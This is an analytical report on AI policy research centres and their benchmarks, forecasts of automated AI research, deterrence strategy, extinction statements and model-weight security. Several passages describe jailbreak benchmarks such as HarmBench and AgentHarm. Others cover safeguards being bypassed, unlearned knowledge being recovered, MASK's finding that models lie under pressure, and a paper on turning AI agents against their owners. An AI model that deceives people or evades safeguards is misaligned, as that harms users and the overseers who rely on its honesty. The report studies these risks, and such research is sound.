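The Supply Chain Explorer does a similar job for semiconductors. It divides chip production into stages, from design through manufacturing to packaging, and shows the tools and materials each stage needs and the countries and companies that supply them. A user can look for steps with very few suppliers, where a government might consider export controls. The 2025 update added China's progress in making its own chips and showed where the United States still has a large lead. The tool is better at showing who supplies what today than how quickly a country could replace a supplier it has lost.

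CSET also publishes a series of English translations of foreign documents, many of them Chinese. Readers who don't know Chinese can see a whole policy text instead of only the sentences an analyst chose to quote, which gives them some protection against selective reading. Ben Murphy, who helped with translation for both procurement studies, also co-authored *Harnessed Lightning*.

Project ATLAS, new in 2026, builds on the Map of Science. The Data team plans to use language models to extract metadata (structured facts about each piece of research) from large, messy collections, then organise and describe the world's research and look for emerging areas. Because a model can process a paper on the day it appears, ATLAS might detect a new topic before citations accumulate. The risk is the same as in the contract study, but on a larger scale. A model that misread one paper in fifty would introduce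 20,000 errors into a collection of a million, and if it misread one field or language more often than others, the map would be biased. Published error rates, broken down by field and language, would let users assess both problems.

### A question without enough data

Analysts can count contracts and papers because these are public. AI companies publish much less about how far they use AI to do AI research. This information matters because AI systems that improve their successors might make progress too fast for people to follow. In July 2025, CSET therefore held a closed day-and-a-half workshop with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes where the participants agreed and disagreed.

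The participants agreed that leading companies already used their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them to the public. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Participants also broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration, or "intelligence explosion", was possible and justified preparation now, but differed widely on how likely it was.

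They disagreed about how far automation would go. Toner and colleagues traced the dispute to four pictures of how research works:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more of the work. Each gain speeds up the next, and the boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early.
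- **Bottleneck.** AI speeds up some tasks but cannot do others, and the slow ones limit the whole.
- **Expanding pie.** AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

The bottleneck idea comes from Amdahl's law in computer science. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go only ten times faster, because people would still need as long as before for the remaining tenth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether that last tenth exists and whether AI will eventually do it too.

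Participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI research became fully automated. Some thought a system able to do it would be good at almost everything. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in laboratories and factories, before it could do much in other fields. If the second group is right, governments would have some time to respond.

Evidence may not settle these disputes in advance, because each side can explain away evidence for the other. At the time of the workshop, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a basic limit, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software around the model. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous, since coding may be unusually easy to specify and check.

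Participants still wanted better indicators, and Toner and colleagues proposed three kinds. The first is general ability, such as completing long or messy tasks and learning new skills on the job. The second is benchmarks for AI research itself, which they divided into four levels: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the highest two. The third is evidence from inside companies, including how large a task they give AI, how far their private models are ahead of public ones, and what their researchers think is happening.

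Of the general abilities, only the ability to complete long tasks already had a good measure. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, and Toner and colleagues described the trend as upward and fairly steady. They thought that a high degree of automation would probably require models to reliably complete tasks that would take a person several months. However, existing tests contain few messy tasks, so the rising trend may overstate how ready models are for real research.

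Since the workshop, there has been new evidence on another indicator, researchers' own impressions. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) read the letter as claiming that the companies are close to full automation. The letter is stronger evidence than the workshop's anecdotes because so many insiders signed it, but unlike a survey, it doesn't include employees who disagreed.

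The IFP team examined the claim and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but was still uncertain how much this would speed up advances in AI capabilities. The dispute over how much work AI can take over has therefore narrowed, but whether AI progress will explode or fizzle remains open, much as the workshop report predicted.

The report's advice on disclosure has also spread. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the economics blog Noahpinion that presents the IFP proposals, draws on CSET's findings to call for more openness about five subjects, including companies' progress in automating research and any incidents during that work. The two sources are not wholly independent, since Saif Khan co-wrote both the workshop report and the IFP study.

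The workshop report was reviewed less heavily than the procurement studies; two people, including LaPointe, are thanked for commenting on drafts. Its main safeguard was the range of people at the workshop, who included Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Larsen helped write the report, and two of its diagrams are adapted from Kapoor's, though Kapoor was not an author. Discussions at the workshop also led to a joint article in November 2025, in which members of the two camps set out what they agreed on.

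## How the Center for AI Safety combines benchmarks, public statements and campaigning

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) produces more of its own evidence than CSET, which works mostly from existing records. CAIS writes tests and runs AI models through them, and it is far readier to campaign. *AISN #45* (2024), its review of the year, divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. Field-building means recruiting and equipping other people to work on safety, and in 2024 it included a textbook, an online course with 240 participants and free computing time. Advocacy covers public statements and lobbying by the charity's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

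In 2024 the Action Fund organised a bipartisan congressional letter asking for $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress provided the money. That year the American and British institutes used CAIS's HarmBench benchmark to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. CAIS's lobbying may therefore have helped fund a government tester that used a CAIS benchmark, though this account comes from CAIS, and Congress might have provided the money anyway.

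### A rule against making models more capable

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) bars its researchers from work that improves safety only by improving a model's general capabilities, according to *CAIS AI Safety Research*, a page listing its papers. A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. But the same model would also be more useful to an attacker and possibly harder to control.

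*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues on a team led from CAIS, examined how often people confuse progress in safety with progress in general capability. The team gave each of many models a single score for general capability and checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Scores on most benchmarks, including many safety ones, rose with general capability and with training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. CAIS's own benchmarks can be tested the same way, since a benchmark is probably measuring capability if its scores simply improve as models get bigger.

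| Benchmark | What it contains | What a higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | More capability |
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | More capability |
| WMDP | Questions related to dangerous knowledge | More hazardous knowledge |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, plus methods of attack | Weaker safeguards |
| MASK | Questions that put pressure on a model to lie | More honesty |

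MASK most clearly separates safety from general capability. It first establishes what a model treats as true, then tests whether the model contradicts this under pressure. Larger models answered more accurately but were no more honest. HarmBench also does well, since it found that larger models were not reliably harder to attack. WMDP scores do rise with capability, but a higher score is worse for safety, so developers cannot present it as a safety gain.

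CAIS itself labels the first two benchmarks in the table "capability benchmarks". They don't technically break the rule, because measuring a model does not improve it. However, a hard and famous test gives developers a target, and companies now advertise their scores on Humanity's Last Exam when they release a model. CAIS argues that governments cannot oversee abilities that nobody has measured. That is reasonable, but it is a different principle from the one in the rule, and CAIS would do better to state it openly.

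The list also includes papers from 2019 and 2020 on how pre-training, the main source of a modern model's general ability, makes models more robust. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote them before CAIS existed, so they are not violations, but they show how hard it is to separate work on robustness from work on general ability.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. By 2024 leading models were getting most of its questions right. CAIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, set out to write a harder test. They invited specialists around the world to send in questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. Each question needed a single answer that a grader could check and that a quick web search would not find.

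Contributors put each question to several leading models before submitting it, and only questions that the models failed went on to review. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate training rated these and suggested changes, and organisers and further experts made the final choice. The public set had about 3,000 questions in January 2025 and was later reduced to 2,500. The organisers kept other questions private so that they could tell whether a developer had trained its model on the published ones.

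This filter made low scores at launch almost inevitable, because it had removed the questions that existing models could answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3% and its reasoning model o1 about 9%. Within two weeks, OpenAI reported 26.6% for Deep Research, a system that could search the web. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools in November 2025, and Anthropic reported 53% for Claude Opus 4.6 with tools in February 2026. More capable models have followed. Scores with and without tools are not directly comparable, but models clearly went from failing almost every question to answering about half of them in little more than a year.

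The filter also made errors in the answer key more likely, because models can get a question "wrong" when the official answer is mistaken. A model would have to reproduce those errors to score 100%. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined. The exam's organisers did their own check and put the figure at about 18%.

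### Attacks, hazardous knowledge and paid work

HarmBench (2024) measures how easily an attacker can get a model to do something harmful. It has 510 harmful requests, automated methods for disguising or altering them, and a separate model that detects whether the target complied. The score is the share of attacks that succeed. In the original comparison, every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked on all of them.

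HarmBench has no simple score history because the result depends on which attack the tester uses. A model that refuses all the published requests may still fail against a new attack. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests, the American institute found that publicly known attacks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Defences have also improved. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) developed "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. CAIS says that breaking a model trained this way took 20,000 attempts in a competition with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes.

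A later benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an AI agent a high score only if it completes malicious tasks as well as agreeing to them. This addresses a weakness in such tests, since an attack can make a model agree to help but leave it too confused to do the task. AgentHarm has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories. Leading models complied with a surprising number of these requests even without an attack.

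The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests models' knowledge of biological, chemical and computer security with multiple-choice questions, 4,157 in the first version and 3,668 in the later one. The questions cover background knowledge as a stand-in for more dangerous material, so that CAIS could publish the test without publishing dangerous instructions. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly when the test appeared, which left little room to measure improvement in later models.

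WMDP also measures "unlearning", or training a model to lose particular knowledge. The WMDP team's own method lowered a small open model's biology score almost to the level of guessing, with little loss of general ability. The CAIS rule is meant to favour this kind of work. Other researchers later recovered much of the knowledge with a little extra training, so the method had mostly hidden it rather than removed it.

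The Remote Labor Index (October 2025), another joint project with Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in areas such as design, architecture and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is now useful mainly as a baseline. At the time it was a good corrective to exam results, because models that could answer graduate-level questions were still producing corrupt files and unfinished work.

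### What a policymaker can learn from a saturated benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Researchers then lose interest in it, but it may still be useful to officials. Saturation shows that models have gained a capability, and the dates of earlier scores show how quickly they gained it. The time models took to go from failing one test to near-perfect scores is a rough guide to how much time there will be for a new rule before they saturate the next test.

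Officials can also keep running an old test on cheaper models and on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. If a small open model reaches the WMDP score that only the best closed model managed two years earlier, many more people can get at the knowledge it tests, even if the best models have not improved. A saturated test of safeguards can still show whether a new model is worse than its predecessor. If the new model fails against attacks that the old one resisted, its developer should explain why.

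None of this establishes whether a high score leads to harm. WMDP does not measure whether a model would help a novice through practical laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which CAIS researchers helped to write, comes closer by asking about practical problems and comparing models with specialists. A minister can understand that comparison without knowing how hard the questions are. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

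### Deterrence by sabotage

CAIS's strategy papers are about what governments should do if benchmark scores keep rising. The best known is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate every other country. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would try to stop any state that came close. They could begin by spying and covertly sabotaging a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this has less reason to make the attempt. The three call this stand-off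 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists. The other two parts of their strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

The nuclear analogy is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is an unmistakable event. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, during a research project, at a moment nobody can define precisely. It could act too early, over an ordinary training run, or wait too long. The paper's answer is for states to tell each other in advance what they would not tolerate and how they would escalate. That would help, but governments often keep their red lines vague on purpose.

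Another difficulty for MAIM is that rivals can easily see a large data centre from above but would struggle to detect a better training method, which a few researchers may be able to develop in secret. Defenders of MAIM can answer that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets and that a would-be saboteur needs only a strong suspicion. That is true, but a state that acts on a mistaken suspicion could start a war.

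The threat's credibility is also doubtful. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and decided against it. Limited sabotage is plausible, since the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but it may only delay a project and teach its owner to hide or harden the next one. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping data centres away from cities and opening them to some inspection to reduce that danger.

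MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what states might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. The third part of the strategy also conflicts with the first, since a state that builds up its military AI will look to its rivals as if it is seeking dominance. CAIS has continued this work in *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* (May 2026), in which Khoja, Kim and colleagues consider how a rival might turn a country's own AI agents against it.

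### One sentence on extinction

CAIS had become widely known three years earlier through a 22-word statement, published on 30 May 2023, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives at Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

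The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has a preamble more than twice as long as the statement itself, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. In it, the organisers explain that many experts found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI, and that a short statement was meant to make this easier. The statement was also meant to create common knowledge, so that each worried person could see how many others were worried and know that the others could see it too.

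A short statement also leaves less to disagree with. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and anyone who signed it had to accept that remedy. The CAIS statement proposes no remedy. TechTarget took it as a call for global regulation, but a signatory could equally have wanted more research, a treaty or voluntary standards. The heads of the companies building the technology could therefore sign it without committing themselves to anything. Some critics thought that attention should go to harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions. The wording does not exclude work on such harm, but public attention is limited and extinction is more newsworthy.

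### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS's next major statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, targeted a single company, Anthropic. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories object that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

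The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS organised the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

About 90 people had signed by the time Anthropic went public, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists. Several heads of groups campaigning for a pause signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hinton and Bengio are not on the list. Verdon probably doesn't mind that Anthropic loosened its safety pledges, so the breadth of the coalition suggests that signatories distrust Anthropic, not that they agree on what should happen instead. Some signatories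 also run or invest in other AI companies.

The charge about pledges refers to a specific event. According to CAIS, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitments to pause on its own if necessary from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company argued that pausing alone would leave it behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, published by CAIS, describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which each company that loosens its commitments speeds up development and gives the others a reason to do the same. A pledge to pause alone may achieve little, but abandoning it can still make it harder to get all developers to pause together.

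The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who defended the draft. Cimino wrote that it put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that Anthropic had asked for too little in this one.

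Anthropic's public answer to its critics that week was general and addressed none of the three charges. When trading opened, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an obsession with safety had been "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A better answer would have been that he and Altman had both called in September for AI development to slow down, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported. That call is hard to reconcile with a simple picture of a company bent on winning a race.

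Defenders of companies in Anthropic's position usually argue that these companies cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. The day after the statement, Nate Soares, a signatory who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed this defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He did not claim to know whether it ever justifies building superintelligence, but he argued that a company that takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do all it can to change the circumstances that supposedly leave it no choice. By this standard, a call for a slowdown counts in Anthropic's favour, but a weak bill counts against it.

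### Hendrycks's call for an indefinite pause

On the day the statement appeared, the moderator at the DealBook Summit in New York introduced Hendrycks as someone who had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier, according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*. His best-known advisory posts were at Elon Musk's xAI, from 2023, and at Scale AI, from 2024, each for a token salary of one dollar. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company, and gave up his stake in 2024 after critics said he could profit from a California safety bill that CAIS's lobbying arm had sponsored. Leaving the advisory posts removed an obvious objection to the statement, since xAI competes with Anthropic, but he had left so recently that readers may reasonably remember the connection.

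Hendrycks told the summit he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and narrow systems, such as DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, would be exempt. During the pause, developers could make their models more secure and help patch critical infrastructure. He also thought the midterm elections had shown politicians how strongly voters felt about AI, and that people in Washington could now discuss a pause openly.

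This is a large change from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote. The paper rejected a moratorium on the grounds that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and that nobody could verify compliance. The politics may have shifted since, but the problem of verification remains. On the same panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

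How far he is right depends on the size of the training runs the ban covers. The largest runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could watch a limited number of data centres and leave private computers alone. CAIS had already brought together 20 people in August 2024, 14 of them professors who specialise in hardware security, to discuss how to govern AI chips. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit during an indefinite pause, and each reduction would bring more machines under inspection.

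The exemption for selling access creates a more immediate problem. The same chips can train a model or run one for customers, and modern training also involves running a model many times and rewarding its better answers. Inspectors would therefore have to know what a data centre was computing as well as how many chips it held. This would be much more intrusive than anything AI companies have accepted so far, though far less intrusive than watching every citizen.

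## How other centres produce forecasts, security standards and proposed rules

Anyone who wants to limit the largest training runs, as Hendrycks does, needs to know how large a run is, but AI companies rarely publish this. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimates the size of runs from outside the companies, and forecasters and policy researchers at other centres rely on its estimates. It is small for that role, reporting 21 full-time staff in 2025 and spending of $5 million (Epoch AI, 2026).

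### Counting operations and watching data centres

For a language model, researchers usually estimate training compute like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the chips run the model forwards to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations.

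Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters in use, because using the total could overstate the compute several times over.

If a company keeps these numbers secret, an analyst can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, though a training run might average 40% of that. At that rate, 32,000 H100s would take about three months to do 10^26 operations.

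A site with that many chips is hard to hide. Since 2025 Epoch has used satellite images and permits to track the computing power, electricity use and construction schedules of the largest data centres. Successive images show when a building gets its roof or its electrical substation. The cooling equipment outside is a better guide to capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the site's power supply. Permit applications often list backup generators, which gives a second estimate. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 32,000 chips in the example need about 45 megawatts.

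Satellite images show how much a site could compute but not what it is computing, and coverage is uneven. In January 2026 Epoch was still seeking funding to extend its satellite tracking to China and other countries, which any international limit on AI training would have to cover.

Epoch also measures how capable AI models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks into one number, which remains useful after models score near the maximum on individual benchmarks.

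### How METR measures a time horizon

An index score ranks models, but it does not tell an outsider what they can do. METR's researchers use a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the team fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is:

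chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and *k* equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need, not how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish a task much faster than a person would.

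A 50% success rate is too low for most work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. In this model, the agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. They also found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people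 METR had tested.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If the faster rate continued, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work in under ten months. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected this to take up to five years. But under the constant-failure model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

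The horizons are much less certain than the trend. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, and for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When METR changed its set of tasks for that version, the horizon of one GPT-4 model fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. A month later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) pointed out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the November tasks were new, comparing 12 hours with 27 would give a misleading growth rate.

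*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis with allowances for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI models, so moving from a three-minute horizon to half an hour was much easier than moving from half an hour to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

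Company data suggest that models do much worse on real work than METR's trend implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of that trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use by their own researchers. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolations are not METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the method. But it is hard to attribute such a large gap to the method alone, and METR's tests are tidier than most jobs.

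### What the AI Futures Project got right and wrong

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses these measurements to forecast when AI will take over AI research. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company month by month. AI fully automates the company's coding early in 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. China steals one of the company's models. In one ending AI kills almost everyone, and in the other the United States slows AI development in time to prevent this. The authors presented the scenario as plausible, and some of them expected it to take longer.

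Their later forecasts moved back, then forward again.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario with fully automated coding in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
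| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

They define "automated coding" as the point when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the project's assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, though most of the scenario's descriptions of events were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario was still right about the general direction, and its predictions were specific enough for others to check.

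By their own account, the forecasters then became too cautious. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

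Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their estimates of when the superhuman researcher will arrive range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

The February date is the least convincing. To get it, the forecasters kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate. The model had assigned that estimate a low probability, so the whole model may be wrong, and the few runs that matched may have done so by luck. The forecasters looked into this but could not determine what had gone wrong.

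METR's estimate is also hard to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues say the assessment was the biggest single reason they changed their minds.

Personal judgement matters a lot in this kind of forecasting too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the team had found better ways to forecast automated coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would correspond to it. The team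 preferred to extrapolate from how much AI was speeding up software engineers, although that evidence relies heavily on engineers' self-reports.

The different forecasts are also not fully independent. Lifland has used Epoch's index as an input, and one of the November methods comes from Tom Davidson, who was on Epoch's board at the start of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, was on the board at the same time. When these groups agree, it is partly because they use one another's data and assumptions.

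### Whether checkable tasks are a good guide

Three well-known sceptics announced a new research nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, on the day the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They would study how to make trials faster instead of assuming either that superintelligence will remove the delay or that nothing can.

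Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The 2026 article discusses AI that automates AI research at greater length. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

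In training, developers can automatically reward correct answers to coding and mathematics problems. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR's November tests showed the same weakness. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the top two on its index. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects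 of an employee.

This is good evidence that AI could not replace research staff in late 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2027, since METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. The argument about slow institutions doesn't settle the question for 2027 either, because an AI company can reorganise its own research in weeks, even though hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt AI. If one company did automate its research successfully, slow adoption elsewhere would limit the economic effects but would not make the AI system safer.

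### Security levels for model weights

Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. To steal the model, a thief needs to copy only its weights, the parameter values learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and remove its safeguards without paying to train it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, sets out what protecting the weights would require. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw, and defines five security levels, each by the most capable attacker it could probably stop.

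| Security level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers seeking easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
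| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

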